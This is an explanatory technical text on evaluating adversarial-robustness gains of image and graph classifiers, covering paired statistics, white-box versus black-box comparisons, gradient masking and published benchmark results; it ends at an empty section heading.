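Suppose the undefended model gets 135 of the 300 inputs right and the defended model gets 165, a gain of 10 points. Let b be the number of inputs that only the defended model gets right, and c the number that only the undefended model gets right. If b = 45 and c = 15, the 95% margin is 4.9 points. If the defended model gets right every input that the undefended model does, plus 30 more, then b = 30 and c = 0, and the margin is 3.4 points. If success on one model is independent of success on the other, b is about 91 and c about 61, and the margin is 8.0 points, the same as without pairing. Pairing therefore narrows the margin to the extent that the same inputs are hard for both models.

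The two accuracies are 45% and 55% in all three cases, so readers can't work out the paired margin from them. Miller advises publishing the paired standard error and the correlation as well. Pairing requires only that the original inputs be the same. The attacker can, and usually should, alter them separately for each model.

Pairing also reduces the number of inputs needed. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of 5 points when accuracies are near 50%, an evaluator needs about 1,570 inputs per model without pairing. With pairing, about 620 are enough if the models disagree on a fifth of the inputs.

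These formulas assume that the inputs are independent, but malware samples from one family may evade a detector together, and the three thresholds in the malware study reuse many of the same programs. In one reading test, Miller found that accounting for questions that shared a passage tripled the standard error. *evalci* (2026), a software library for such comparisons, resamples whole groups of related items instead of single items. It also corrects for making many comparisons at once, which matters when someone picks the best of eight defences.

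None of this accounts for chance differences between training runs. An evaluator can estimate these by training several copies of each model, or by running a null test, a comparison in which the true effect is zero. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) compares two samples from the same model in its null test. For a robustness gain, the equivalent would be to compare two undefended networks trained from different random starting weights. If one scores 3 points higher than the other, a 3-point gain from a defence is weak evidence that the defence helps.

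### An interval for a ratio

For a ratio of mean perturbation sizes, η, the margin is easier to calculate on a logarithmic scale. Let v_D and v_V be the standard deviations of the defended and undefended sizes, each divided by its own mean, and let r be the correlation between the two sizes across inputs. Then

SE(ln η) ≈ √( (v_D² + v_V² − 2r·v_D·v_V) / n )

The 95% interval runs from η divided by e^(1.96·SE) to η multiplied by it. With 300 inputs, a ratio of 4 and both v's equal to 0.8, the interval is 3.5 to 4.5 if the sizes are uncorrelated and 3.7 to 4.4 if r is 0.5.

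The bootstrap needs no such formula and also works for a ratio of medians. The evaluator draws 300 inputs at random from the original 300, with repeats allowed, and keeps each input's two perturbation sizes together. They compute the ratio, repeat the draw several thousand times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary for a simple average but reasonable for more complicated estimates. For a ratio of accuracies or success rates, some draws may have a zero denominator. If that happens often, the data are too sparse for a ratio, and the difference is better to report.

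## Why white-box and black-box numbers cannot be compared directly

A matched baseline and shared test inputs make a robustness gain meaningful at one access level, but they don't make it comparable with a gain at another. If a defence adds 50 points against white-box attackers and 20 against black-box attackers, the model may still be safer from the black-box attackers. The two gains start from different baselines, and the attacks used to measure them may find different shares of the model's errors.

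### Why a white-box attacker is never weaker

A white-box attacker has a copy of the model, so they can run any black-box attack on it, answering the queries themselves without a query budget. If the attack uses only labels, they can ignore the output scores. A model's true accuracy under attack is the accuracy that the best possible attack at a given access level would leave, which may be lower than any measured figure. If the model, inputs, goal and perturbation budget stay the same, this true accuracy can't be higher against a white-box attacker than against a black-box one. Likewise, the true minimal perturbation can't be larger for the white-box attacker.

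A white-box attacker with unlimited computing time could find by search any picture within the budget that a transfer attacker uses to fool the model, even if they lack the transfer attacker's training data. The transfer attacker uses that data to build a substitute for the model, which the white-box attacker doesn't need because they have the model itself. Any picture that fools the model also proves that an error exists within the budget, no matter who found it.

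Mahmood and colleagues note that cryptographers rely on the principle that a system secure against a stronger attacker is also secure against a weaker one, but that this does not always hold for machine-learning defences. The principle does hold if "secure" means secure against every possible attack. But papers report the results of particular attacks, and a particular white-box attack can be less effective than a particular black-box one.

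### Gradient masking

When a defence appears stronger against white-box attacks than black-box ones, the usual cause is gradient masking, which hides the model's errors from attacks that follow its gradient but not from other attacks.

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) gives a clear example in thermometer encoding, a defence that replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, a value of 0.66 becomes 1111110000. A tiny change to the pixel usually leaves the row unchanged, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. The defence's designers wrote a white-box attack for the encoded images and used it for adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.031 (about 8/255), the defended model kept 80% accuracy under that attack.

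The designers also tried a transfer attack, using pictures made on an ordinary adversarially trained network, and accuracy fell to 67%. The white-box attack had therefore missed errors, and the true white-box accuracy was at most 67%. It was lower still if the white-box attack fooled some pictures that the transfer attack didn't.

Athalye and his co-authors then built an adaptive attack that ran the model normally to get its answer, but replaced the encoding's abrupt steps between zero and one with a smooth ramp when computing the gradient. Accuracy fell to 30%. In the same study, adversarial training without the encoding kept 47%. The encoding therefore lowered accuracy by 17 points relative to that baseline, although it had appeared to raise it by 33.

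Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from a 2018 conference, including thermometer encoding, all presented as robust to white-box attacks. Seven relied on masked gradients, and the new attacks broke six of them completely and one partially. Some of the seven transformed each picture at random, which makes a single gradient unreliable, so the attacker averages the gradient over many random draws. Others passed the picture through a long computation in which the gradient vanishes or explodes. For these, the attacker can use a simpler approximation of the computation or rewrite the problem to avoid it.

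Athalye and colleagues also list five signs of gradient masking:

- One-step attacks do better than multi-step attacks.
- Black-box attacks do better than white-box attacks.
- Attacks with no limit on the perturbation fail on some inputs.
- Random sampling finds errors that gradient attacks miss.
- A larger perturbation budget does not raise the attack success rate.

The signs can reveal masking, but their absence doesn't rule it out. Suppose a model's true white-box accuracy is 10%, but its measured accuracy is 50% under a white-box attack, because of masking, and 60% under a black-box attack. The black-box figure is higher, as it should be, but the white-box figure is 40 points too high. *Defense Through Diverse Directions* (2020) makes the related point that high white-box accuracy with only fair black-box accuracy can indicate a mixture of masking and real improvement. In *Gradient Obfuscation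 Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) object that researchers had come to treat the five signs as a sufficient test, although the signs don't cover every case of masking.

Current evaluations partly deal with masking by running several kinds of attack. One of the four attacks in AutoAttack is score-based and uses no gradients, so it can find some of the errors that a masked gradient hides. But AutoAttack runs the same four attacks on every model, so it can't replace an adaptive attack. And at least one recent study, the 2026 comparison by Scionis and colleagues, included no gradient-free attack.

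### Gains have no fixed order

Even if every attack found every error, the white-box gain could be larger or smaller than the black-box gain. In this invented example it is larger:

| | White-box | Black-box |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Undefended accuracy under attack | 0% | 40% |
| Defended accuracy under attack | 50% | 60% |
| Gain | 50 points | 20 points |

The defended model is safer from the black-box attacker, keeping 60% accuracy compared with 50% against the white-box attacker. The black-box gain is smaller because the undefended model already resisted 40% of the black-box attacks, so even a perfect defence could have added only 60 percentage points.

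To see what decides the order, let V be the undefended model's accuracy and D the defended model's, with a subscript W for white-box and B for black-box. The difference between the two gains is

(D_W − V_W) − (D_B − V_B) = (V_B − V_W) − (D_B − D_W)

Each bracket on the right-hand side is the accuracy that a model keeps because the attacker lacks the weights. In the example, secrecy preserves 40 points for the undefended model and 10 for the defended one, so the gains differ by 40 − 10 = 30 points. Because the white-box attacker has the advantage, neither bracket can be negative, but either can be the larger. The white-box gain is larger than the black-box gain if secrecy preserves less accuracy for the defended model than for the undefended one, and smaller if it preserves more.

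Mustafa, Khan and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Defense by Restricting the Hidden Space of Deep Neural Networks*, report a larger gain against black-box attacks than against white-box ones. They train a network to keep its internal features for different classes far apart, and add adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, an undefended ResNet-110 kept 0.01% accuracy under white-box PGD and 29.1% under PGD images transferred from a VGG-19. The defended ResNet-110 kept 46.7% and 88.8%, so the gains are 46.7 points white-box and 59.7 points black-box.

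Which of the two gains is larger depends on the substitute model. Mustafa and colleagues also attacked their network with pictures made on a different adversarially trained model, and its accuracy was 71.7% instead of 88.8%. They don't report the undefended ResNet-110's accuracy on those pictures. If it was still 29.1%, the black-box gain would be 42.6 points, slightly below the white-box gain. They also take the defence's higher black-box accuracy as evidence that it doesn't mask gradients, but a defence that masks gradients can also have higher accuracy under black-box attacks than under white-box ones.

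### Does adversarial training help less against black-box attackers?

Rahmati and colleagues found that adversarial training produces a smaller robustness gain against black-box attackers than against white-box ones. Because this gain is a ratio, it can't show that an adversarially trained network is an easier target for a black-box attacker.

The half-distortions from the ROBIC benchmark show why white-box and black-box numbers cannot be compared directly. For the white-box attack, the half-distortion was 0.10 on the regular torchvision ResNet-50 and 2.56 on the adversarially trained one, a ratio of 26. For the black-box attack, the corresponding values were 2.77 and 9.88, a ratio of 3.6. Yet the black-box attacker still has to change the trained network's pictures nearly four times as much as the white-box attacker does.

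The ratio is lower for the black-box attack because hiding the weights already gave the regular network some protection. Without the weights, the attacker needed perturbations about 28 times as large on the regular network, but only about 4 times as large on the adversarially trained one. Subtracting the half-distortions instead of dividing them reverses the result, with adversarial training adding 2.46 against the white-box attack and 7.11 against the black-box attack.

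"Gains less" therefore means that adversarial training multiplies the black-box attacker's task by a smaller factor than the white-box attacker's. For someone running a service that never releases its weights, the useful comparison is between 2.77 and 9.88. The ratio of 26 applies to an attacker who has the weights, and the drop from 26 to 3.6 doesn't mean that adversarial training has made the service less safe.

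### How a weak attack changes a ratio

The black-box ratio may also be lower because of how the attacks work. If a decision-based attack runs out of queries early, much of the measured perturbation is distance that it could have removed by continuing.

Suppose this leftover distance is the same for both networks. Taking the two DeepFool sizes, 0.209 and 3.618, as the true minimal perturbations, the measured ratio is

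(3.618 + c) / (0.209 + c)

where c is the leftover distance:

| Added to both sizes | Regular | Adversarially trained | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.209 | 3.618 | 17.3 |
| 0.1 | 0.309 | 3.718 | 12.0 |
| 1 | 1.209 | 4.618 | 3.8 |
| 5 | 5.209 | 8.618 | 1.65 |
| 20 | 20.209 | 23.618 | 1.17 |

Each network is equally robust in every row, but the ratio falls towards 1 as the attack gets weaker. Even an excess of 0.1 cuts the ratio by nearly a third, because it barely changes the larger size but increases the smaller one by almost half.

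A weak attack can leave the ratio unchanged, raise it or lower it. If the attack makes both perturbations 10 times too large, they become 2.09 and 36.18, and the ratio is still 17.3. If it works normally on the regular network but adds 5 to the perturbation on the adversarially trained one, as could happen with gradient masking, the ratio rises to 41. If it adds 5 only on the regular network, the ratio falls to 0.69, and adversarial training seems to do harm.

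An equal excess on both networks would produce both patterns that Rahmati and colleagues found. The black-box ratios would be below 17 and would rise as extra queries removed more of the leftover distance. In the earlier *GeoDA* paper, GeoDA's median perturbation on a regular ResNet-50 was about 40 times DeepFool's after 20,000 queries, so the attacks were probably still some way from the nearest errors. But that doesn't show the excess was equal, so the flat-boundary explanation could still be right. Publishing both perturbation sizes at every query budget, as well as their ratio, would help distinguish the two explanations. If the difference between the sizes stays roughly constant while the ratio rises, leftover distance is the simpler explanation.

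The low ratio can still be correct for an attacker limited to 1,000 queries. If no better attack exists within that limit, the attacker does need perturbations of about the measured sizes on both networks. But the ratio would then describe what attackers can do under that limit, and wouldn't show that adversarial training had moved errors less far from the inputs.

### Measured accuracies are upper bounds

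An attack may miss some of a model's errors, but the errors it finds are real, so measured accuracy under attack is never below the true value, apart from sampling error. *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* (Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues, 2023) describes attacks as giving an upper bound on robustness for this reason. A measured gain is the difference between two such upper bounds, so it can be higher or lower than the true gain.

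Let m_D be the amount by which the measured accuracy of the defended model exceeds its true accuracy, and m_V the same for the undefended model. Then

measured gain = true gain + m_D − m_V

Suppose the true accuracies are 10% without the defence and 40% with it, so the true gain is 30 points. An attack that is too weak can overstate or understate this gain. One that finds every error in the undefended model but leaves the defended model at 65% gives a gain of 55 points, while one that leaves the undefended model at 35% and the defended model at 45% gives a gain of 10 points.

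If the attack reduces the undefended model's accuracy to 0%, it can't have missed anything there, so m_V is zero and the measured gain is an upper bound on the true gain. Strong white-box attacks often do this, so a published white-box gain is usually an upper bound. Black-box attacks often leave the undefended model's accuracy well above zero. A better attack could then lower the accuracy of either the defended or the undefended model, so a published black-box gain may be too high or too low.

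Attacks give only an upper bound on a model's true accuracy under attack, but certificates can supply a lower bound. A certificate is a mathematical proof that no change within the budget can make the model err on a given input. Suppose certificates cover 40% of the inputs for the defended model, and attacks leave it with 55% accuracy and the undefended model with 5%. The defended model's true accuracy is then between 40% and 55%, and the undefended model's is between 0% and 5%, so the true gain is between 35 and 55 points.

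### One attack for both models or the strongest for each

An evaluator can run one fixed attack on both models or look for the strongest attack on each. Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, published enough results to compare the two approaches. They tested Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, and a version adversarially trained with a one-step attack that pushes the picture towards the label the model considers least likely. The budget was 16/256 in ℓ∞, and each test used 10,000 pictures. Subtracting their error rates from 100% gives these accuracies:

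| Attack | Undefended | Adversarially trained | Gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| White-box, one step | 30.4% | 73.4% | 43.0 points |
| White-box, small random move, then one step | 20.0% | 35.2% | 15.2 points |
| White-box, two steps | 13.7% | 41.7% | 28.0 points |
| Strongest of these three for each model | 13.7% | 35.2% | 21.5 points |
| Strongest transfer attack for each model | 48.8% | 59.2% | 10.4 points |

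With the one-step attack, the defended model's white-box accuracy (73.4%) is higher than its black-box accuracy (59.2%), which is a sign of gradient masking. Training had made the loss surface sharply curved very close to each picture, so the gradient there was a poor guide to the loss farther away. The one-step attack reached about 19% of the loss that a multi-step attack could reach on the undefended model, but only 7% on the trained model. A small random move before computing the gradient takes the attacker out of the sharply curved region. Adding this move cut the trained model's accuracy by more than half and reduced the gain from 43.0 points to 15.2.

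The two-step attack was strongest against the undefended model, and the random-move attack was strongest against the trained one. Using the strongest attack on each model gives a gain of 21.5 points, which is higher than with the random-move attack alone and lower than with the two-step attack alone. This gain is still only an estimate, because the trained model remained vulnerable to attacks with more steps, so its true white-box accuracy was lower than 35.2%.

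Athalye and colleagues suggest choosing the strongest attack separately for each picture. Suppose one attack succeeds on pictures 1 to 40 out of 100 and another succeeds on pictures 31 to 70. An evaluator who chooses either attack for the whole test set would report 60% accuracy. Choosing an attack for each picture would give 30%, because at least one attack succeeds on each of the first 70 pictures.

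Whichever method the evaluator uses, they should put the same effort into attacking both models. If they work for a week on an adaptive attack against the defended model but use default settings on the undefended one, the measured gain will be too small, unless the default attack already reduces the undefended model's accuracy to 0%. A black-box evaluator therefore often has to work on both attacks.

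A fixed attack is still the right choice for some questions, such as how a new defence would do against attackers who don't know about it. Mujkanovic and colleagues accept that this matters in practice, because real attackers rarely know everything about a model. But the evaluator should describe that attacker explicitly, because otherwise the result may mix two access levels. For example, if the evaluator makes the attacked pictures using the undefended model and then tests them on both models, the undefended model faces a white-box attack while the defended one faces a transfer attack.

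A difference in access can create a gain without any defence. Tramèr and colleagues also tested Inception v4, an ordinary newer classifier. On images made with a one-step attack on Inception v3, v3's accuracy was 30.4% and v4's was 60.8%. Presented as a defended version of v3, v4 would have shown a gain of 30.4 points. When the images were made on v4 itself, its accuracy was 39.8%, only 9.4 points above v3's.

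### Seven defences for graph networks

Mujkanovic and colleagues found the same problem throughout research on graph neural networks. These models classify the nodes of a network using each node's own features and those of its neighbours. The attacker adds or removes connections, up to a limit called the perturbation budget. Most papers had developed their attacks against an undefended graph convolutional network (GCN) and then tried them on the defence.

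Before running any experiments, Mujkanovic and colleagues sorted 49 published defences into categories and chose seven to cover the main approaches. They built adaptive white-box attacks for each defence, and tuned both the defences and the GCN for robustness so that poor settings would not make either look worse than it was. At each budget they kept the strongest attack found for each model, including attacks built against the other models, and measured the area under the resulting robustness curve. When attacks targeted the whole test set, they counted only the area above the accuracy of a network that ignores the graph's connections, because below that level the operator would do better to discard the graph.

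The measured areas were 40% lower on average under the adaptive attacks than under the transferred attacks. Almost half the defences did worse than the undefended GCN, and most of the others made little difference. GRAND and Soft-Median-GDC kept some gain in some settings, but less than their designers had reported.

The loss in gain can be much larger than 40%, because the 40% is the drop in the defended model's robustness. Suppose the area is 0.50 for a defence and 0.35 for the GCN, so the gain is 0.15. If a better attack cuts the defence's area by 40%, to 0.30, and the GCN's area stays the same, the gain becomes −0.05.

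SVD-GCN lost the most. It replaces the graph with a simplified version that keeps only the main patterns of connection, which filters out many of the connections that earlier attacks added. The adaptive attack estimates how much of each new connection would survive the simplification and chooses those that survive best, which often link to nodes that already have many neighbours. On one citation network, changing 2% of the connections brought accuracy below 24%. The first working version of this attack took about three days to develop, while the attack on another defence, Jaccard-GCN, took about half an hour.

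The attacks that worked best on one defence often differed from those that worked best on another. When the researchers tried each model's attacks on all the others, the attack designed for a model was the strongest against it in 15 of 16 cases. They suggest using their collection of attacked graphs as a first test for new defences, but warn that passing it isn't enough. For example, SVD-GCN would partly pass if the collection left out the attacks designed for it.

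The main results come from two small graphs of about 2,500 and 2,100 nodes, and the best defences differed between them. The study left out adversarial training, so it gives no estimate of how much robustness that would add. But the comparison with the GCN is unusually fair, because the standard attacks already suited the GCN well and the researchers also tuned the GCN.

### What to report

A report of a robustness gain should give the accuracy of the defended and undefended models at every access level tested. Athalye and colleagues recommend stating what the attacker knows, such as the architecture, weights, training data and any randomness, because researchers use "white-box" and "black-box" in different ways. The report should also give the perturbation budget, the query budget, the number of inputs and the attacks tried on each model.

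This table does so for an invented classifier. The evaluator tested 1,000 pictures with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, counted all of them, and used the strongest untargeted attack found for each model at each level:

| Access level | Query budget | Undefended | Defended | Gain within the level |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No attack (clean accuracy) | | 94% | 86% | −8 points |
| White-box | No limit | 0% | 50% | 50 points |
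| Score-based | 5,000 per picture | 12% | 55% | 43 points |
| Decision-based | 5,000 per picture | 40% | 60% | 20 points |
| Transfer, no queries | 0 | 35% | 74% | 39 points |

Each gain is the difference between the two accuracies in its own row. Subtracting the undefended white-box accuracy from the defended decision-based accuracy would give 60 points, but 40 of those come from taking away the attacker's access to the weights and scores.

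Readers can also use the columns to check the attacks. If any black-box accuracy is lower than the white-box accuracy for the same model, the white-box attack missed some of the model's errors, and the evaluator should lower the white-box accuracy and recalculate the gain. The decision-based accuracy shouldn't be lower than the score-based accuracy, since both attackers have the same query budget and the score-based attacker can ignore the scores. The transfer accuracy can be higher or lower than the decision-based accuracy.

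## What experiments find when one defence faces several kinds of attacker

Dong, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness*, complained that researchers tested most defences against only a few attacks. They ran 15 attacks on 16 models, eight for CIFAR-10 and eight for ImageNet, and covered white-box, transfer, score-based and decision-based attackers.

### One set of defences, four kinds of attack

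The CIFAR-10 tests used all 10,000 test pictures and an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. Subtracting the accuracy of an ordinary ResNet-56 from each defended model's accuracy gives these gains, in percentage points:

| | White-box BIM | Transfer BIM | Score-based NES | Score-based NATTACK |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Undefended accuracy | 0.0% | 70.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial training with PGD | 48.3 | −0.1 | 65.5 | 48.6 |
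| TRADES, a variant of adversarial training | 56.8 | 1.9 | 66.7 | 55.8 |
| Random self-ensemble | 23.5 | −10.3 | 79.7 | 48.6 |
| ADP | 12.2 | 1.1 | 12.1 | 2.4 |
| JPEG compression | 3.2 | −11.4 | 2.1 | 0.0 |

The random self-ensemble adds noise inside the network and averages several noisy predictions. It has the largest gain against NES, which estimates the gradient from the scores at random points near the picture. Dong and colleagues think the noise makes those estimates useless. NATTACK instead learns a distribution of perturbations that are likely to fool the model, and it cut the self-ensemble's accuracy from 79.7% to 48.6%. Both attacks use the same scores and were limited to 20,000 queries, so the self-ensemble's true accuracy against an attacker with that access is at most 48.6%. On ImageNet, too, the two randomised defences did better than the others in most of the score-based and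 decision-based tests.

Adversarial training shows no gain in the transfer column because of the choice of substitute. Pictures made on weak models rarely fooled the two adversarially trained networks, so Dong and colleagues used the TRADES network as the substitute for every other model, and the PGD-trained network as the substitute for TRADES. Pictures made on a robust network don't often fool an ordinary one either, which left the undefended ResNet-56 at 70.3%. An attacker trying to fool that network would have picked an ordinary substitute.

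The ranking also changed with the perturbation budget. Under white-box attacks, TRADES was more accurate than PGD training at a budget of 0.05 (about 13/255) and less accurate at 0.15 (about 38/255). Dong and colleagues therefore recommend publishing two curves, one of accuracy against the perturbation budget and one of accuracy against the number of iterations or queries.

The same experiment lists median minimal perturbations, so gains can be calculated as ratios. With PGD training, the median was about 15 times that of the undefended ResNet-56 under white-box BIM, 12 times under NES, 15 times under NATTACK and 1.1 times under transfer BIM. These ratios are rough because the undefended medians are as small as 0.002 and are reported to only three decimal places. Still, the ratios for the score-based attacks, NES and NATTACK, are about as large as the white-box ratio, unlike the decision-based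 ratios that Rahmati and colleagues measured.

The designers supplied the models already trained, so the ResNet-56 is a closely matched baseline only for JPEG compression, which ran on top of it.

### Thirteen black-box attacks on one pair of networks

A benchmark first released in December 2024, and revised since, has a better-matched baseline. It tests two ResNet-50 networks for ImageNet, one with ordinary training and one with adversarial training, using untargeted attacks on 5,000 images with an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255.

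Nine of the 13 attacks were transfer attacks. Square, which is score-based, changes random square patches of the picture and keeps the changes that help. SignFlip is decision-based. The other two combine substitute models with queries. BASES attacks a weighted mixture of ten substitutes and adjusts the weights after each query. TREMBA uses substitutes to learn a compact code for perturbations, then searches that code by querying the target.

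Here are the attack success rates for five of the attacks, with white-box AutoAttack for comparison:

| Attack | Kind | Ordinary ResNet-50 | Adversarially trained | Gain in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MIM | Transfer | 57.77% | 1.53% | 56.2 |
| LGV | Transfer | 90.11% | 1.33% | 88.8 |
| BASES | Transfer and queries | 81.08% | 2.83% | 78.3 |
| TREMBA | Transfer and queries | 89.56% | 3.56% | 86.0 |
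| Square | Score-based | 79.04% | 16.06% | 63.0 |
| AutoAttack | White-box | about 100%, assumed | 43.84% | about 56 |

Eleven of the 13 black-box attacks succeeded less than 4% of the time on the adversarially trained network, although most of them had succeeded more than 40% of the time on the ordinary one. (The highest published rate on the ordinary network, 99.95% for an attack called Admix, is doubtful, because another table in the same work gives 77.90% for the same attack and budget.)

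The benchmark has no AutoAttack result for the ordinary ResNet-50, so the 100% is an assumption. It is fairly safe, since strong white-box attacks nearly always defeat an undefended network. The adversarially trained network's 34.96% accuracy under AutoAttack and the 43.84% success rate don't add up to 100%, so the success rates seem to count only pictures that the network classified correctly before the attack, about 62% of the total.

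Giving the attacker more computation hardly helped. With four times the effort, BASES succeeded on 2.56% of pictures and TREMBA on 5.24%. For BASES, the extra effort meant more computation on the substitutes, not more queries. In a separate test at 16/255, doubling the queries raised BASES's success rate only from 13.76% to 14.05%, while TREMBA's rose from 32.67% to 37.78%.

### Does this contradict the 2021 result?

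Rahmati and colleagues concluded that adversarial training adds less against decision-based attackers than against white-box ones. In the ImageNet benchmark, by contrast, most black-box gains are larger than the white-box gain of about 56 points, some of them much larger. But the two studies used different attacks and scales.

SignFlip, the only decision-based attack in the benchmark, fits the 2021 result quite well. It succeeded on 4.29% of pictures for the adversarially trained network and on no more than 40% for the ordinary one, so the gain is at most about 36 points. This is well below the white-box gain, though mainly because SignFlip, with 1,000 queries, was weak even against the ordinary network.

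The change of scale could reverse the order even if the attacks were the same. In the ROBIC benchmark, adversarial training multiplied the half-distortion by 26 for the white-box attack and by 3.6 for the decision-based one. Applying ROBIC's exponential formula at a distortion of 5 gives these accuracies:

| Attack | Ordinary | Adversarially trained | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| White-box | 0.0% | 15.7% | 15.7 points |
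| Decision-based | 22.3% | 42.8% | 20.5 points |

So the white-box gain is about seven times as large on one scale and smaller on the other, for the same networks and attacks.

On ImageNet, AutoAttack found errors within the budget for 43.84% of the pictures, and the best black-box attack found them for 16.06%. For someone who runs a service with secret weights, these figures are encouraging about adversarial training, at least against the attacks that existed. They are weaker evidence about what a determined attacker could do, because a better black-box attack could close some of the gap.

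### Changing the substitute

The ImageNet benchmark also tested transfer attacks built on robust substitutes, an obvious way to try to strengthen them. The success rates for BASES and Ghost, a transfer attack that randomly perturbs the substitute's internal connections, show the effect. Swin-L is a large adversarially trained transformer.

| Attack | Substitutes | Ordinary ResNet-50 | Swin-L | Difference |
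| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BASES | Ordinary | 81.08% | 1.26% | 79.8 points |
| BASES | Robust | 17.94% | 12.55% | 5.4 points |
| Ghost | Ordinary | 49.36% | 0.53% | 48.8 points |
| Ghost | Robust | 17.95% | 8.16% | 9.8 points |

With the better substitute for each target, the difference is 68.5 points for BASES and 41.2 for Ghost. None of these numbers is strictly the gain from a defence, because the two targets have different architectures. But they explain how Dong and colleagues, who used robust substitutes, could find no transfer gain from adversarial training, while the later benchmark, which began with ordinary substitutes, found gains of up to 89 points.

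Robust substitutes lowered the success rate, averaged over the attacks, by 35 points on the ordinary ResNet-50 and raised it by 6 points on the robust targets. This is likely because a robust target's gradients point in directions closer to those of a robust substitute, a similarity the researchers confirmed on 1,000 pictures. LGV gained little from robust substitutes because it trains its substitute further at a high learning rate, which removed the robustness completely.

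A defence that does well against white-box attacks can have a particular weakness to transfer attacks. Of the nine defended networks in the benchmark, the one with the lowest AutoAttack success rate (25.48%) combines a robust network with an ordinary one. The transfer attack BASES fooled it 4.77% of the time, compared with 2.36% for an adversarially trained ResNet-18 whose AutoAttack success rate was twice as high. This is probably because the ordinary network in the combination resembles the attacker's substitutes.

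### A setting that helps against one black-box attacker and hurts against another

A defence can also have a positive gain against one black-box attacker and a negative gain against another. In *Tuning for Two Adversaries*, Zimmer and Karame (2026) changed only ordinary training settings, such as the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights. They tested each CIFAR-10 model on 1,000 pictures at 8/255. The transfer attacker used ten substitutes of various architectures, all trained with default settings. The query attacker used Square with 500 queries per picture.

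For a single ResNet-18, their results are:

| Training | Clean accuracy | Under transfer attack | Under query attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Default, learning rate 0.1 | 95% | 0% | 26% |
| Learning rate 0.0001 | 83% | 48% | 13% |
| Settings tuned for both attacks | 87% | 51% | 30% |
| JPEG compression | 85% | 35% | 30% |
| Adversarial training | 86% | 69% | 68% |

Lowering the learning rate to 0.0001 raises robustness by 48 points against the transfer attacker but reduces it by 13 points against the query attacker. Both attackers are black-box, so no single "black-box gain" can describe the effect of this change.

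Zimmer and Karame report that lowering the learning rate improves robustness to transfer attacks by up to 64 percentage points, while raising it improves robustness to query attacks by up to 28 points. They measured these gains on an ensemble of three networks, each trained on its own share of the data. Lowering the rate from 0.4 to 0.001 increased the ensemble's accuracy under transfer attack from 2% to 66%. Raising it from 0.0001 to 0.1 increased accuracy under query attack from 20% to 48%.

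The default learning rate is 0.1, so most developers would start there. Lowering it to 0.001 raises accuracy against the transfer attacker by 59 points, from 7% to 66%. The default already gives the best result against the query attacker, so raising the rate gains nothing there.

The effect has the same direction on ImageNet, but the accuracy losses are larger. Reducing the value from 0.1 to 0.001 raised accuracy under transfer attack from 11% to 20%, but lowered it under query attack from 34% to 12% and lowered clean accuracy from 69% to 47%.

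### The smoothness argument

Zimmer and Karame use smoothness, which is how little the gradient of the loss changes as the input changes, to explain the opposite effects. Earlier work had found that training with a low learning rate tends to end at a sharp minimum, where a small change to the weights raises the loss steeply. At sharp minima, the loss also tends to curve more as the input changes, so a low learning rate should give a less smooth model.

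Smoothness should help against query attacks. Zimmer and Karame base this on a result from Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues that a flatter loss raises the lower limit on the size of a fooling perturbation. That limit describes how far away errors are, which matters to every attacker, but not how many queries it takes to find them. Rahmati and colleagues argued that flatness also makes errors easier to find. Both arguments can be right, and the experiment measures the net effect for one attack, Square with 500 queries, against which smoother models usually did better.

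For transfer attacks, the argument depends on whether the target's gradient aligns with the substitute's. The attacker's substitutes have default settings and are fairly smooth. If the target is less smooth, its gradients align less with theirs, so a perturbation that raises the substitute's loss raises the target's loss less.

Zimmer and Karame support this with an upper bound on the probability that an attack transfers. The bound is a sum of two terms, one for each model, of the form

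ξ / (m − εB(1 + √((1 + S)/2)) − σε²)

ξ is the model's average loss on ordinary pictures, m the smallest loss for any wrong label, ε the perturbation budget, B the largest gradient length and σ the largest curvature. S is the similarity of the two models' gradients, which is 1 when they point the same way. The bound falls as S falls but rises with σ, because a larger σ makes the denominator smaller. So a less smooth target lowers the bound only if its gradients differ enough from the substitute's to offset the extra curvature.

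With m = 2, εB = 0.5, σε² = 0.1 and S = 1, the denominator is 0.9. Doubling the curvature reduces it to 0.8 and raises the term by an eighth. If S also drops to 0, the denominator becomes 0.95 and the term is slightly lower than at the start. But a lower upper bound doesn't guarantee that fewer attacks transfer, so the measured accuracies are better evidence for the effect than the bound is.

These results also cover only one particular transfer attacker. An attacker who suspected that the target was trained with a low learning rate could train the substitutes with a low rate too. The 48-point gain might shrink against that attacker, since matching the substitute to the target made a large difference in the ImageNet benchmark.

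### Tuning for both attackers

Zimmer and Karame searched 100 combinations of learning rate, weight decay, momentum and batch size for settings that work against both transfer and query attacks. They aimed to maximise clean accuracy and the lower of the two accuracies under attack. They report gains of up to 43 points against transfer attacks and 10 against query attacks.

The baseline for these figures is an average over all the settings tried in the earlier experiments, including some that nobody would choose, although the caption of the results table calls it the default. Their other results include the real default, so the gains over it can be calculated:

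| Set-up | Clean accuracy | Transfer | Query |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One network | −8 | +51 | +4 |
| Seven networks, each with all the data | −6 | +47 | +6 |
| Five networks, data split evenly | −2 | +17 | −1 |
| Three networks, data split unevenly | 0 | +30 | +5 |

The gains against transfer attacks are large, but the gains against query attacks are small enough to be chance, given 1,000 pictures per attack and a search that picks the best of 100 results. The tuning mostly removes a weakness to transfer attacks without making the model worse against query attacks, which is still useful.

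Adversarial training did better than tuning against both attackers in all four set-ups, by 21 points on average. The gap was largest, at 38 points, for one network under query attack. Zimmer and Karame argue for tuning because it takes little compute. Adversarial training can take up to 40 GPU hours per model, while the tuned models needed fewer passes through the data than the default ones. The search for settings also takes compute, since it trains a model for each combination.

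### Reporting a gain for each attacker

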